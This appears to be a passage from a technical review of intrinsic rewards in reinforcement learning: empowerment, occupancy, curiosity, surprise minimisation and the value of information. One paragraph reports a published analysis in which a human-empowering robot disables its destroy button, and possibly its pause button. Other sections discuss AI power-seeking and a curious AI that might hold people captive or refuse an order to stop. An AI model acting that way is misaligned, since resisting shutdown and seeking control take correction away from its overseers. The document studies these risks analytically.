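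How much empowerment an agent gains from picking something up also depends on how far ahead it looks. Suppose a key opens a second room as large as the first. If the agent's horizon is just long enough to reach every cell of both rooms with the key in hand, picking up the key doubles the number of cells within reach and adds 1 bit of empowerment. With a much longer horizon, the agent has time to fetch the key and still go anywhere, so the second room counts as reachable before it has the key, and picking up the key adds nothing. In general, if an agent in a predictable world can undo every move and looks far enough ahead, its empowerment is the same in every position. Only an irreversible move can change its empowerment, and only by lowering it, because the agent could already reach anything it can reach afterwards. A far-sighted empowered agent therefore avoids traps but has little reason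 to gather anything, unless it would lose the chance by waiting, for instance because its energy is running out.

In practice, horizons are short because the number of action sequences grows so quickly. Five actions make 3,125 sequences of five steps and almost ten million of ten. In a noisy world, the maximum mutual information is also hard to find. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) describes the calculation as notoriously computationally demanding and proposes an approximation. A common shortcut, effective empowerment, drops the maximum and uses the mutual information that the agent's actual behaviour produces.

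Empowerment handles the noisy television well. A screen that the agent can't influence adds no empowerment, and a remote control that brings up random pictures adds at most 1 bit, because the agent controls only whether to press it. Unpredictable agents nearby can even reduce empowerment. In *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise*, simulated agents avoided colliding with others purely by maximising empowerment, since contact with an agent they couldn't predict reduced their control.

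Empowerment is weaker as a motive for exploration. The agent needs a model of what its actions do before it can calculate its empowerment, and the formula doesn't reward improving that model. If the agent wrongly believes a door is locked, it has no reason to try the handle. Effective empowerment may do better during learning. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) cites several studies in which it improved both learning and exploration.

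### A force towards open futures

A related idea came from physics. Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, considered all the paths a system might take from its present state over a fixed period and proposed a force that pushes it towards states with more varied futures:

F = T∇S

S is the entropy of the future paths, ∇S points in the direction in which that entropy rises fastest, and T sets the strength of the force. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) describes the effect as a drive towards nearby states from which more paths are open, with every available path equally probable. In the simplest case, which *Causal Entropic Force!* (2014) quotes from the *New Yorker*, a particle in a box moves to the centre, where it can go in any direction. Wissner-Gross and Freer also reported that their force produced tool use and social cooperation in simple simulated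 systems.

Within months, Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, objected to the mathematics. If a system moves in discrete steps, with random jolts of the same size everywhere, the uncertainty about each step is the same wherever the system is, so the entropy of a whole path is the number of steps times a constant. This entropy doesn't depend on the starting point, so its gradient is zero and there is no force. A force can appear where the noise varies from place to place, as it would if a wall blocked some of the jolts. Kappen added that in continuous time the entropy depends on a reference process that the original paper did not specify. Canessa (2013), in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)*, called the claim about the diversity of future paths "only partially true".

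Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis attacked the work in the *New Yorker*. The science writer Philip Ball at first defended it, but in *Stuck in the middle again* (2013) he conceded that their main target was what Wissner-Gross was claiming for the idea on behalf of his start-up, Entropica, rather than the paper itself. Ball still found the paper interesting and soberly presented.

Even where the force exists, it differs from empowerment in that path entropy counts every future the system might reach, whether or not an agent could choose it. Random motion therefore raises path entropy.

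### Staying alive in order to keep moving

The maximum occupancy principle goes further and drops task reward as the purpose of behaviour. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, proposed that an agent's goal is to move through as many different sequences of actions and states as it can. From a state s, it maximises the expected value of

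Σ γᵗ [α · H(A|sₜ) + β · H(S′|sₜ, aₜ)]

The first entropy measures how varied the agent's choices are, and the second measures how unpredictable their results are. The weights α and β set the balance between them. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues showed that entropy is the only measure that gives rarer paths more credit, varies smoothly and adds up step by step.

A dead agent can only stay dead, so both entropies remain zero. An agent that can choose freely among nine moves receives a reward of ln 9, or about 2.2, at every step. At γ = 0.99, doing this forever has a total discounted value of about 220, compared with 0 for death. The agent gets no reward for food itself, but food allows it to keep moving.

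The first experiment put an agent in a grid of four rooms, each with a small food source in one corner. Each step used one unit of energy. The occupancy agent built up its reserves and went into all four rooms, and it visited every cell unless the food was very meagre. A food-seeking agent lingered at one source, even though it took random actions often enough to match the occupancy agent's lifespan. An agent that only moved at random starved before it had explored much of the grid. When energy ran low, the occupancy agent stopped varying its behaviour and headed straight for the food.

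In another world, a cat chased a mouse that had a refuge and one source of food. The occupancy agent, as the mouse, learned to lure the cat around an obstacle and then go and eat. It circled in both directions about equally often, while a mouse rewarded with 1 for each step it survived went clockwise 90% of the time. A simulated cart balancing a pole would "die" if the pole tilted more than 36° or the cart hit the edge of its track. The agent rewarded for survival kept the pole nearly upright. The occupancy agent swung it from side to side and used much more of the permitted range, including more of the space near the deadly limits, though it had every reason not to cross them.

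Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues ran empowered agents in two of the same worlds, and both agents made little use of the options they had open. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022), the agent in the rooms calculated its five-step empowerment at each neighbouring position and moved to wherever it was highest. It settled in the middle of a room and left only to get food when its energy ran low. The agent with the cart held the pole upright, because that unstable position leaves the most outcomes open.

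Noise affects empowerment and occupancy objectives differently. In one version of the four rooms, every action in one room led to a random neighbouring cell. An agent has little control there, so its empowerment is low. An occupancy agent with β above zero values the unpredictable results, and goes to that room if β is large enough. Far-sighted agents spent less time there because they couldn't reliably get food.

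### One family of formulas

Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, derives several of these rewards from one scheme, in which the agent keeps something as varied as possible subject to a constraint. Empowerment fits most directly, since its formula is the variety of outcomes minus the part that the actions don't determine. Maximum occupancy also rewards variety but seems to drop the constraint. If β is negative, though, the agent avoids unpredictable results while still varying its actions, which is close to empowerment.

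Kiefer treats active inference in the same way. In this theory from neuroscience, an agent acts to make its observations match those it expects or prefers, and it also seeks information that reduces its uncertainty. When all courses of action are equally risky, meaning that their predicted outcomes are equally far from the preferred ones, the theory reduces to empowerment. Causal entropic forces correspond to the case where an agent acts only at the first step and then lets the system run.

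Kiefer's argument is conceptual and includes no new experiments. Having the same form also doesn't imply the same behaviour, since changing the sign of β turns attraction to a noisy room into avoidance.

Kiefer's sharpest point is that death has zero entropy in the occupancy experiments because the programmers modelled it as a single state with nothing to do. A real organism that dies breaks down and mixes with its surroundings, which raises entropy. An agent that maximised the entropy of the whole system should therefore favour death, unless it already distinguished itself from its environment. With β = 0, as in most of the experiments, the agent avoids this problem because only its own actions count and a dead agent takes none. But that setting already builds in the distinction. On Kiefer's account, the survival instinct comes from how the designers divided the world into agent and environment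 as well as from the drive to keep moving.

### Learning distinguishable skills

In another branch of this work, the agent learns a repertoire of behaviours that an observer could tell apart. In *Diversity Is All You Need* (2019), Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues had the agent draw a skill number z at random at the start of each episode. A second network, q, watched the states the agent visited and guessed the number. The reward was

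log₂ q(z|s) − log₂ p(z)

With four equally likely skills, the agent receives a reward of 2 bits when q assigns probability 1 to the correct skill and 0 bits when q assigns it probability 1/4. Simulated robots trained with this reward learned to walk and jump without a task reward.

The reward reaches its maximum once the skills are perfectly distinguishable. Four skills that end in four neighbouring cells already meet that condition, so this term alone gives the agent no reason to go to the far side of the room. The method adds a bonus for varied actions, which helps to spread the skills out.

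The score is also an estimate of mutual information, here between skills and states. On average it is lower than the true value by the divergence between q's guesses and the correct probabilities, so improving q raises the score even if the agent's behaviour stays the same. Researchers call this a variational estimate, and the same shortfall is a problem when a theory of power-seeking uses one.

### Power as an end in itself

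Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that a universal agent can pursue power as an end in itself as well as a means to reward. Most accounts treat it as a means. They study AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, which weighs every computable environment and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Their analysis uses Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023. Self-AIXI predicts its own behaviour with a weighted mixture of policies, ζ, and picks the best action given that prediction, rather than searching through all future sequences of actions.

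Catt and colleagues proved that, under suitable conditions, Self-AIXI's expected return approaches AIXI's in the long run. This is the best-supported step in the argument, but it is about reward rather than control.

Hayashi and Takahashi then have the agent maximise

Q(a) − λ · ln[π*(a) / ζ(a)]

where Q(a) is the expected return of action a, π* is the optimal policy and λ is a weight. They interpret the second term as an empowerment bonus. Their abstract describes it as an established part of Self-AIXI, but the paper itself says that the original agent is the case λ = 0, which has no such term. The sign is also a problem. If π* would take an action 90% of the time and ζ only 30%, the logarithm is about 1.1, so a positive λ lowers the score of an action that the agent should take more often. The text says the term nudges the agent towards π*, which would need a negative λ, and the appendix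 uses both signs.

The link to empowerment comes from an equation in which variational empowerment equals true empowerment minus the divergence between π* and ζ. To make this link, the paper equates the optimal policy with the probability that an observer who saw the outcome would assign to each sequence of actions. That is a choice of interpretation, since the best action and the action one would infer from its result need not agree. The paper then states that as the agent learns, the divergence goes to zero and empowerment is therefore at its maximum.

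The equation shows the gap between the agent's estimated and true empowerment closing. In the corner of the grid, the agent's true two-step empowerment is 2.58 bits. If its estimate starts at 2 bits, learning can raise the estimate to 2.58 while the agent stays where it is. The derivation does not show that the agent will move to the middle of the room, where true empowerment is 3.70 bits. Convergence of returns also does not guarantee that the gap closes, because two policies can earn the same return with different actions.

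If an agent is rewarded for sitting in the corner, AIXI would stay there, since it maximises only reward, and Self-AIXI would come to earn the same reward. Hayashi and Takahashi accept that their agent matches AIXI's performance in the limit, so any effect of the bonus can last only where it doesn't reduce reward.

If designers reward an agent for empowerment, it will by construction seek control for its own sake and prefer the more controllable of two regions that are otherwise equally rewarding. This would show that AIXI seeks power as an end only if empowerment were already part of AIXI's objective, which the paper doesn't establish.

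Hayashi and Takahashi also treat empowerment and curiosity as the same drive, but the two lead to opposite choices on the alarm machine described earlier. A curious agent picks inspection mode for the information, while an agent seeking empowerment picks play mode, where pressing a button at least changes the display.

### Rewarding people's power instead

If rewarding a machine for its own control makes it seek control, a designer could instead reward it for how much control people have. The machine could then help people without information about their goals, because having more options helps with most goals.

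*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies this to assistants that complete a person's text or code. A language model estimates how likely each continuation is, and the assistant is trained on the longest stretch whose overall probability stays above a threshold. If each word has a probability of 0.9 and the threshold is 0.5, the assistant writes six words and stops, because a seventh would lower the overall probability to 0.48. The assistant therefore fills in the routine parts and leaves the decisions to the person.

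*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* examines how helping one person can reduce another's agency, which it measures by the drop in that person's empowerment.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, replace the measure itself. They object that empowerment counts distinguishable outcomes without asking whether a person could attain a goal. In their version, C(g) is the discounted probability that a person attains goal g, given how people actually behave, and the person's power is

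I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

where the sum runs over all the goals the person might have and ζ is greater than 1. With ζ = 2, someone who can attain any of four goals for certain has 2 bits. If each attempt succeeds only half the time, the sum is 4 × ¼ = 1 and the person has 0 bits.

When there are several people, the robot adds up 2^(−ξI) over all of them, where I is each person's value in bits, and keeps the total low. With ξ = 1, two people with 1 bit each give a total of ½ + ½ = 1. If one of them drops to 0 bits, that person alone contributes 1, so no gain for the other can make up for the loss.

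Heitzig and Potham use simple models to derive what such a robot would do. It would limit the number of options it offers because people make mistakes, whereas a robot that maximised ordinary empowerment would offer as many as possible. The best number is about (e^b − 1)/(ζ − 1), where b measures how reliably the person picks the best option. With b = 2 and ζ = 2, that is about six. The robot would also ask for confirmation before acting, and asking once is best if people press the wrong button 10% of the time and discount each step of delay by 1%. It would make binding promises too, because people can plan better when they know how it will react.

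*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) describes a test of an earlier version in a small simulation. A locked door separated a person from most of a grid, and the robot didn't know where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. It acquired a resource for someone else's benefit, in a world with one person and one useful object.

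Larger worlds raise problems that this one doesn't. The robot's measure of human power depends on the accuracy of its model of the world and of human behaviour, and Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce a convenient but false model that makes people look more powerful than they are. Someone also has to decide which goals to include and who counts as human. The 2026 paper contains no experiments, and both papers call for tests with real people.

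Some of the predicted behaviour is uncomfortable even if the model is accurate. A robot that does research and shares all its findings may gain more than the people it serves, because some of the findings are ones only it understands. It might also mislead people about one another's intentions if false beliefs would help them coordinate. Heitzig and Potham analyse a robot with a pause button and a destroy button. They find that under most settings it leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because a destroyed robot can never help anyone again. The more its help is worth, the more reason it has to disable the pause button as well.

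## Whether different intrinsic rewards produce the same behaviour

An agent rewarded for reaching rare states walks to the end of an empty corridor, while one rewarded for control avoids the end. The curiosity version of the claim predicts that agents with different intrinsic rewards will behave similarly, so it needs more agreement than these two agents show. Researchers have tested this prediction by trying several rewards in the same environment, and the results depend a good deal on the environment.

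### The alarm machine

In the alarm machine of Viteri and colleagues, described earlier, the agent chooses at startup between inspection mode, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and play mode, which keeps the display running. From then on, readings from the display alternate with readings from the alarm. Every reading is one of four labels. In play mode, the agent uses a button to select one of two pairs of labels, and a fair coin determines which label in that pair appears.

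Viteri and colleagues judge which mode is better exploration by asking what each agent's record could substitute for. Someone with the inspecting agent's record can copy the alarm readings and toss coins for the display to produce the kind of record a playing agent would have had, but no one can recover the answer to the startup question from the playing agent's record.

They measure this with an error. Let E be the record an agent collects and T the record someone wants to reproduce. Then

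δ(E, T) = min over G of max over Q of d(G(E), T)

where Q ranges over the possible worlds and G over the rules for turning one record into the other. The distance d is the largest gap between the probabilities that the reproduced record and the real one give to any event. A rule may use chance, but it has to be the same rule in every world.

If the agent inspects with probability s, its error on the startup question is (1 − s)/2. An agent that never inspects has an error of ½, the same as a coin flip, because its record is the same whether the alarm never rings or rings just after the record ends. One policy strictly dominates another if, given enough time, its record can reproduce the other's to any desired accuracy, but the other's record cannot do the same for it. Always inspecting strictly dominates every policy that sometimes skips inspection.

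A count bonus nevertheless favours play over inspection. Over 100 steps, an inspecting agent earns at most about 20.4 from the 1/√N bonus, because all but two of its readings have the same label. An agent that picks play mode and keeps pressing one button earns about 30.

An agent rewarded for surprise receives 2 bits from the first reading in either mode, because that reading is one of four equally likely labels. After that, the coin adds 1 bit to every display reading in play mode, while the blank display in the other mode adds nothing. The agent therefore chooses play mode at any discount factor between 0 and 1.

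Empowerment is 1 bit when the agent's button can change the next display reading, and zero otherwise. A playing agent averages half a bit per step in the long run and an inspecting agent gets nothing, so an agent rewarded for empowerment plays. Looking further ahead doesn't change that choice, at least when empowerment counts only the last reading of each sequence of actions.

An observer might call it convergence when these three agents make the same choice, but they make it for different reasons. If an engineer disconnected the buttons and let the display flicker by itself, the empowered agent would have no reason to prefer play mode, but the other two still would have one.

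Viteri and colleagues tested two more rewards in separate five-state environments, where one startup action reveals an unknown fact about how the environment works. The maximum occupancy principle, with its two weights equal, leads the agent to take that action only a third of the time. The reward for distinguishable skills leads the agent to take it at most half the time.

### When a reward for learning works

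An agent rewarded for information gain chooses inspection on the alarm machine, for any fixed number of steps and any discount factor between 0 and 1. So does an agent rewarded under any of three other scores for a change in belief. The Brier score adds up the squared changes in the probabilities of the possible worlds, the absolute score adds up the sizes of those changes, and the Hellinger score adds up the squared changes in the square roots of the probabilities.

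These four rewards disagree in another example. The agent doesn't know four fair bits, so there are 16 equally likely worlds. One option reveals all four bits at once. The other reveals three of them one at a time and never reveals the fourth. Without discounting, the totals are:

| Reward | All four at once | Three in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 bits | 3 bits |
| Brier | 0.94 | 0.44 |
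| Hellinger | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Absolute | 1.88 | 3.00 |

Under the absolute reward, learning everything at once raises one world's probability from 1/16 to 1 and lowers the other fifteen to 0, for a total change of 1.88. Each step of the slower option rules out half the remaining worlds, for a total change of 1. The agent gets more reward by changing its beliefs in stages, even though it ends up knowing less. Viteri and colleagues show that an agent given either the Hellinger or the absolute reward still prefers the slower option at any discount factor of 0.9 or higher.

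Information gain can leave an agent with no reason to inspect the alarm machine. If the agent neither discounts future rewards nor stops, it gains a total of 2 bits whether it plays or inspects. While playing, it eventually hears any alarm that rings or becomes ever more confident that none will, so on average its uncertainty shrinks to zero.

Viteri and colleagues prove that this can't happen when the number of possible worlds is finite and the agent initially gives each of them some probability. Total information gain and total Brier reward then rise with every strict improvement in exploration. The theorem doesn't cover the alarm machine because the alarm could ring at infinitely many times, and the agent gives very late times almost no probability. The theorem also assumes that the agent updates its beliefs exactly over a known list of worlds, which a neural network doesn't do.

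Schmidhuber proposed compression progress, which rewards an agent when an update to its model lets it describe its past more briefly. Viteri and colleagues test an idealised version with two buttons. The first press of one button reveals an unknown fact, while the first press of the other gives the result of a coin toss. Whichever button the agent presses, the machine then repeats that first reading forever. Both records are therefore one random bit repeated, so a reward that depends only on the record can't depend on which bit was informative. They prove that for any compressor fixed in advance, the buttons can be wired so that no policy gets more reward than pressing the uninformative one. The proof no longer applies if the designer builds knowledge of how the buttons work into the compressor.

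The paper also defines a score that rises with every strict improvement for any set of worlds, by averaging the errors in reproducing other policies' records. No program can calculate this score in general. Complete exploration is impossible in some environments, such as a machine that will answer only one of two questions, whichever is asked first.

A planning study tested finite versions of this score on 22 sets of four or eight possible worlds. It calculated the best three-step plan for each objective, then measured that plan's worst error in reproducing the records of 32,768 four-step plans. Minimising the average error gave a lower worst error than the Brier reward in 18 sets, tied in two and did worse in two. Minimising the largest error, while keeping the Brier reward of the first plan, beat that plan in 15 sets and lost in six. In 21 of the 22 pairs of plans, neither plan's record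 could exactly reproduce the other's, so two agents can earn the same reward for learning but learn different things.

The planning study is weak evidence that the new scores are better. Viteri and colleagues designed the comparisons after looking at the cases, and the new scores had not beaten the Brier reward on an earlier benchmark whose test was fixed in advance.

### Six rewards in the same mazes

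The alarm machine tests what the best possible policies do, whereas *Merits of Curiosity* (Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2025) simulated agents that had to learn. Each agent began without a map, recorded where its actions led, and planned with the resulting model. The paper compared six rewards: novelty, surprise, information gain, empowerment, maximum occupancy, and one that favours both rare states and states that are hard to reach from elsewhere.

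The standard maze had 100 states, 64 of them in four rooms. A "sink" room had 50 extra one-way passages leading in, and a "source" room had 50 leading out. In a "stochastic" room, actions could take the agent to a random neighbouring state. The fourth, neutral room had no special feature.

In mazes with one room of each kind, the agents went to different places. Novelty seekers soon spread their visits almost evenly. Surprise seekers eventually spent much of their time in the stochastic room, and occupancy agents behaved similarly. Agents rewarded for information gain explored well, then drifted towards random behaviour as the reward ran out. Empowered agents mostly stayed in the sink room, because they assumed that untried actions had unpredictable results and so gave them little control. Given a correct map, they spent most of their time in the source room, which offered the most options.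 Belikov points out that an agent can score well on empowerment in a small area if it can switch between many states there.

Even rewards that nearly always rise and fall together can lead to different behaviour. Gruaz and colleagues calculated all six rewards along the path of an agent that moved at random. During learning, surprise, information gain and maximum occupancy had correlations of at least 0.87, since all three are high for an untried action. Once the agent has learned the odds in the stochastic room, surprise stays high there but information gain disappears.

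The best reward for exploration depended on the maze and on how exploration was measured. Across 135 kinds of maze, agents rewarded for information gain did best on average at finding every state and learning an accurate map, while those rewarded for novelty did best at spreading their visits evenly. In another experiment, novelty was among the best rewards when the states lay in a line, but among the worst for discovery and mapping when they branched like a tree. Agents rewarded for novelty sometimes chose a rarely visited state over an untried action, so they missed whole branches.

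An equal mixture of novelty and information gain came close to the best result on every measure in every kind of maze. This is the strongest support for convergence, since designers who want broad exploration may all choose similar mixtures, though their agents would then behave alike because their rewards were similar. All the agents had perfect memory and planned efficiently in small worlds, and Gruaz and colleagues leave open how the ranking would change without those advantages.

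### People and agents in Crafter

*Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared adults, children and learning agents in Crafter, a game resembling Minecraft in which players collect raw materials, build tools and keep up their health, food, water and energy. The people played for up to 20 minutes with no stated aim and no visible score. The agents trained for a million steps, with 13 agents for each of three rewards: one based on entropy, one on information gain, and a task reward tailored to the game.

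Adults outscored the agents with intrinsic rewards on all five measures of exploration, which covered the map and the game's achievements. The agents with the task reward also outscored the intrinsically rewarded agents on most measures. Some good players built on what they had already made, while others tried a wider range of things.

The researchers then calculated how much entropy, information gain and empowerment each player had accumulated. Players with higher entropy and empowerment unlocked more achievements, but information gain was not consistently related to achievements. Entropy rose quickly and levelled off, while empowerment kept rising. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that variety may be the more useful signal early on, and control later.

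These correlations don't show that people were trying to maximise either quantity. A state included the player's inventory, so anyone who collected and built more things would also tend to pass through more varied states. Lidayan and colleagues calculated empowerment from the transitions a player had experienced and added it up over states, so discovering what an action did could raise that total too. Their measure of information gain depended on how often a player had tried each action in each state. As they point out, a player could score well by trying many actions that had no effect.

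The agents trained with the entropy reward ended up with less entropy than the other trained agents. Agents can therefore fail to learn even the behaviour they are rewarded for, which is another reason for caution about assuming that different rewards produce the same behaviour.

The maze and Crafter studies asked different questions about empowerment, so their results may not conflict. Gruaz and colleagues made agents pursue empowerment from the start, with a poor map, and the agents stayed where they were. Lidayan and colleagues measured how much empowerment successful players had gained. Money might show the same pattern. People who have built a business may end up rich, but a beginner who never spent anything would not have built one.

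### Rewarding predictability

Some researchers reward the opposite of novelty. In the method of Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, short for surprise minimizing reinforcement learning, the agent keeps a running estimate p of how often it has met each state during the current episode. Its reward is

r = log p(s)

so familiar states earn more. If the agent has spent 90 of its last 100 steps in one state and 10 in another, the first earns −0.15 in bits and the second −3.3. A count bonus would rank them the other way round.

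In a static world, an agent that minimises surprise can end up doing nothing. Berseth and colleagues say it may find a trivial way to keep its experience uniform, but they expect more interesting behaviour in unstable worlds, where unexpected things happen whatever the agent does. Their example is a robot outdoors in changing weather. Suppose there are eight equally likely kinds of weather, so each step outside brings 3 bits of surprise. If building a shelter and getting used to it adds an extra 30 bits, and nothing surprising happens inside, then ten steps in the shelter save as much surprise as building it added. An agent that looks far enough ahead will build it, even though building is unfamiliar.

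In *Tetris*, blocks keep falling and the board fills up unless the player clears rows. Berseth (2020) reports in *Emergent behavior by minimizing chaos* that after 2,000 rounds of training, the predictability agent played almost perfectly and no longer lost, matching an agent trained on the task reward. An agent with a prediction-error bonus made ever more varied patterns of blocks instead of clearing rows, and its scores got worse. In the shooting game *Doom*, the predictability agent learned to dodge fireballs. In another game, agents had to accept more surprise early on to reach a room their pursuers couldn't enter.

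The clearest contrast involved a simulated human figure sliding towards a cliff, where the two agents responded to the same limit in opposite ways. The agent rewarded for predictability braced itself against the ground and stopped at the edge, while the agent rewarded for prediction error learned to jump off. On a moving treadmill, the predictability agent jumped forward to stay on, and the prediction-error agent rolled around, which produced a greater variety of falls.

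Berseth and colleagues chose environments that suited their method, so the results don't show that predictability is the better reward in general. To test whether an environment is unstable, they compare how varied the states are for agents that seek predictability, seek novelty or act at random. The random agent's states are nearly as uniform as the predictability seeker's in a stable environment, but they vary greatly in an unstable one, where reducing that variety takes skill.

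Combining the two kinds of reward improved results on the treadmill, because an agent can look for actions whose effects it can't yet predict while keeping its overall situation familiar. A person might do the same by experimenting in a warm laboratory.

### The dark room

Surprise minimisation also has a much larger role in neuroscience, where the free-energy principle, developed by Karl Friston and others, holds that living things act and perceive in ways that keep surprise low. The usual objection is that an animal could do this by staying in a dark, quiet room. A review titled *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* quotes a recent version from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who concludes that perception and action must have some further purpose, since staying in the room would be a biological dead end.

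An early statement of the theory, *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, acknowledged that seeking what one expects might appear to rule out exploration, and suggested that an agent could search at random for unsurprising observations. Defenders of the theory now usually reply that critics have misunderstood "surprise". *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* distinguishes H[S], the entropy of an agent's states, from H[S|m], the long-run surprise of those states under the agent's own model m. Evolution and experience build expectations into the model, including that the agent will have food and water. If a person's model gives a probability of 1% to sitting in the dark at noon, each noon in the dark carries 6.6 bits of surprise, even if little in the room changes.

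*Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* makes the same point about preferences and adds that a bat might be content in the room. In active inference, the agent has a second reason to leave, because it values what it could learn.

Some theorists have also replied that agents leave the room because they are optimistic about finding information and useful things outside. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* rejects this because an agent that sought out a dark room would be equally "optimistic" about reaching the state it expected. The paper supports the reply about models instead.

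The reply about models answers the objection, but it leaves no prediction that holds for all agents. An agent stays in the dark if its model predicts darkness and seeks adventure if its model predicts adventure. To tell whether a particular agent will explore, we have to know what its designers or its evolution led it to expect.

This reply doesn't apply to the SMiRL agent, because the agent learns its expectations from the current episode. Left in a dark room, it would soon expect darkness and get a high reward for staying. It acts vigorously only when something outside its control, such as falling blocks or fireballs, keeps disturbing it.

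### Would a curious AI keep people?

When Elon Musk introduced his company xAI in July 2023, he said that the safest AI would be as curious and truthful as possible, because to a superintelligence "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity". He thought the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system were probably less interesting than people, even taken together (Fortune, 2023). According to a transcript on Readwise, the purpose of such an AI would be to understand the universe. Musk preferred this aim to programming an AI with morality, since someone would have to decide whose morality to use. He offered his proposal only as the best idea he had.

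Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) replied within days. It sympathised with the worry about whose morality to program, but pointed out that scientists' curiosity about fruit flies usually ends badly for the flies. A curious AI might find suffering as interesting as happiness, or keep some people happy and use others as a control group. It might also learn what it wanted from a few thousand people, run simulations that take little compute, and get rid of everyone else, or find something more interesting after a thousand years of studying people.

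The rewards in this section allow a more precise test of Musk's argument, because each defines "interesting" differently. A reward for surprise supports his argument least. People are hard to predict, but a fair coin is harder to predict and takes far fewer resources to keep. Astral Codex Ten suggested that random noise might appeal to a curious AI more than people would, and the surprise-seeking agent on the alarm machine makes this kind of choice.

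An agent rewarded for control might try to restrain people, since unpredictable people nearby reduce its empowerment. An agent rewarded for predictability might shut people out, as the robot shuts out the weather, unless it had become familiar with them.

Musk's argument is strongest when the intrinsic reward is information gain. The agent gets no further reward from noise once it has learned the odds, whereas people would give it a great deal to learn for a long time. A patient agent should also be slow to destroy something it doesn't yet understand, because it would lose the answers to questions it hadn't yet thought of. This is a reason for restraint, but it protects people only as a source of information. The agent could also get that information by holding people captive in an experiment, and the protection weakens as the agent learns.

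The alarm machine illustrates how an agent's interest in people could end. The inspecting agent gives up the lively display for good, and by Viteri and colleagues' criterion it loses nothing, because anyone who knows the display's rule can imitate its output. An agent that could imitate people equally well would no longer need them as a source of knowledge. Nobody knows whether any system could learn human behaviour that thoroughly.

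Astral Codex Ten also doubted that a developer could produce the intended kind of curiosity. Training rewards behaviour that looks curious, and many aims could produce that behaviour during training. One such aim is to know the position of every atom in the solar system, which an AI could achieve most easily by emptying the solar system. An AI trained to follow orders could be told to be curious and later told to stop, whereas one whose only aim was curiosity would have no reason to obey an order to stop.

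Schmidhuber has also predicted that curious machines will expand into space. An agent with a count bonus would have a reason to do so if it could plan that far ahead, since almost every place in space is unvisited. An agent rewarded for information gain would go only where it expected to learn something, and it might learn more from a small patch of rainforest than from a vast region of empty space. An agent rewarded for predictability would have a reason to stay at home. The prediction applies more generally if space also supplies energy and materials for building better instruments and computers, but the machine would then go there because those resources are useful whatever it is curious about.

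## Exploration that arises from ordinary task rewards

An agent with no reward for novelty, control or learning may still explore, because what it finds out can help it earn its task reward. The usefulness version of the claim predicts that the agent will stop exploring when exploration no longer increases its expected task reward, and in simple cases we can calculate when that is.

### What a try is worth

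In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that the value of information, the average gain from learning something before choosing, is never negative when learning is free. An agent that reasons correctly about probabilities can always ignore what it has learned and do what it would have done anyway, which earns the same on average. If changing its choice would earn more in even one case, its average goes up.

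Suppose an agent has T steps and two options. The known option gives a reward of 0.5 per step. The unknown option gives either 1 on every step, with probability 0.4, or nothing, and one try shows which. An agent that had to commit to one option now would take the known one, since its expected total reward is 0.5T, compared with 0.4T for the unknown one. If the agent could learn which case holds without using a step, it would choose the better option and expect 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7 per step. The information is therefore worth 0.2T.

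With nobody to ask, the agent has to spend a step on finding out. That step earns 0.4 on average, and each of the remaining T − 1 steps earns 0.7, so the total is

0.4 + 0.7(T − 1) = 0.7T − 0.3

With one step left, trying the unknown option gives an expected total reward of 0.4, compared with 0.5 for not trying it. With two steps left, trying it is better, at 1.1 compared with 1.0, and with 100 steps the totals are 69.7 and 50. An agent with an infinite future and discount factor γ should try the unknown option if γ is above 1/3. With a long enough future, even an option that is unlikely to be good is worth trying. If the chance that it is good were only 1 in 100, trying it once would still raise the expected total for an agent with at least 100 steps left.

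All this assumes that the agent can go back. If the bad outcome instead ends all reward, trying the unknown option earns 0.4T on average, which is less than 0.5T however long the future is. The agent still learns as much from trying, but after a bad outcome it can no longer use what it learned. It should therefore try the option only if the chance of success is above one half or the prize is above 1.25 a step. Learning the outcome without trying the option would still be worth 0.2T, so the agent has a reason to inspect the option from safety but not to try it.

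Most real mistakes fall between these two cases. If recovering from the bad outcome takes k unrewarded steps, trying is worthwhile only when T is more than 1.5(k + 1). If recovery takes ten steps, T must be at least 17. An agent that explores only when it is useful therefore has a reason to test actions it can undo, but not to test limits for their own sake.

### Planning through one's own learning

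The value of a try is easy to work out in the two-option example, but in a larger environment the agent has to plan over its own future beliefs. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) uses the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, a model that goes back to Richard Bellman and Robert Kalaba in 1959. In an ordinary decision process, the state is where the agent is. Here the state also includes everything the agent has observed so far, so each action can change both where the agent is and what it knows. An agent that maximises expected return in this larger process explores exactly as much as its task reward justifies, without any bonus.

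Their example is a caterpillar that hatches on a weed. It can eat there for a sure reward of 21, or lose 5 by crawling to a nearby bush, which has better food in 10% of the possible worlds. If the discount factor γ is high enough, so that the caterpillar cares enough about the future, its best plan is to check the bush, stay if the food is there, and otherwise return to the weed for good. If γ is low enough, its best plan is to eat the weed and never find out whether the bush is better. An optimal learner can thus end up with a worse policy than the best one available, because looking for the best one would have sacrificed too much reward.

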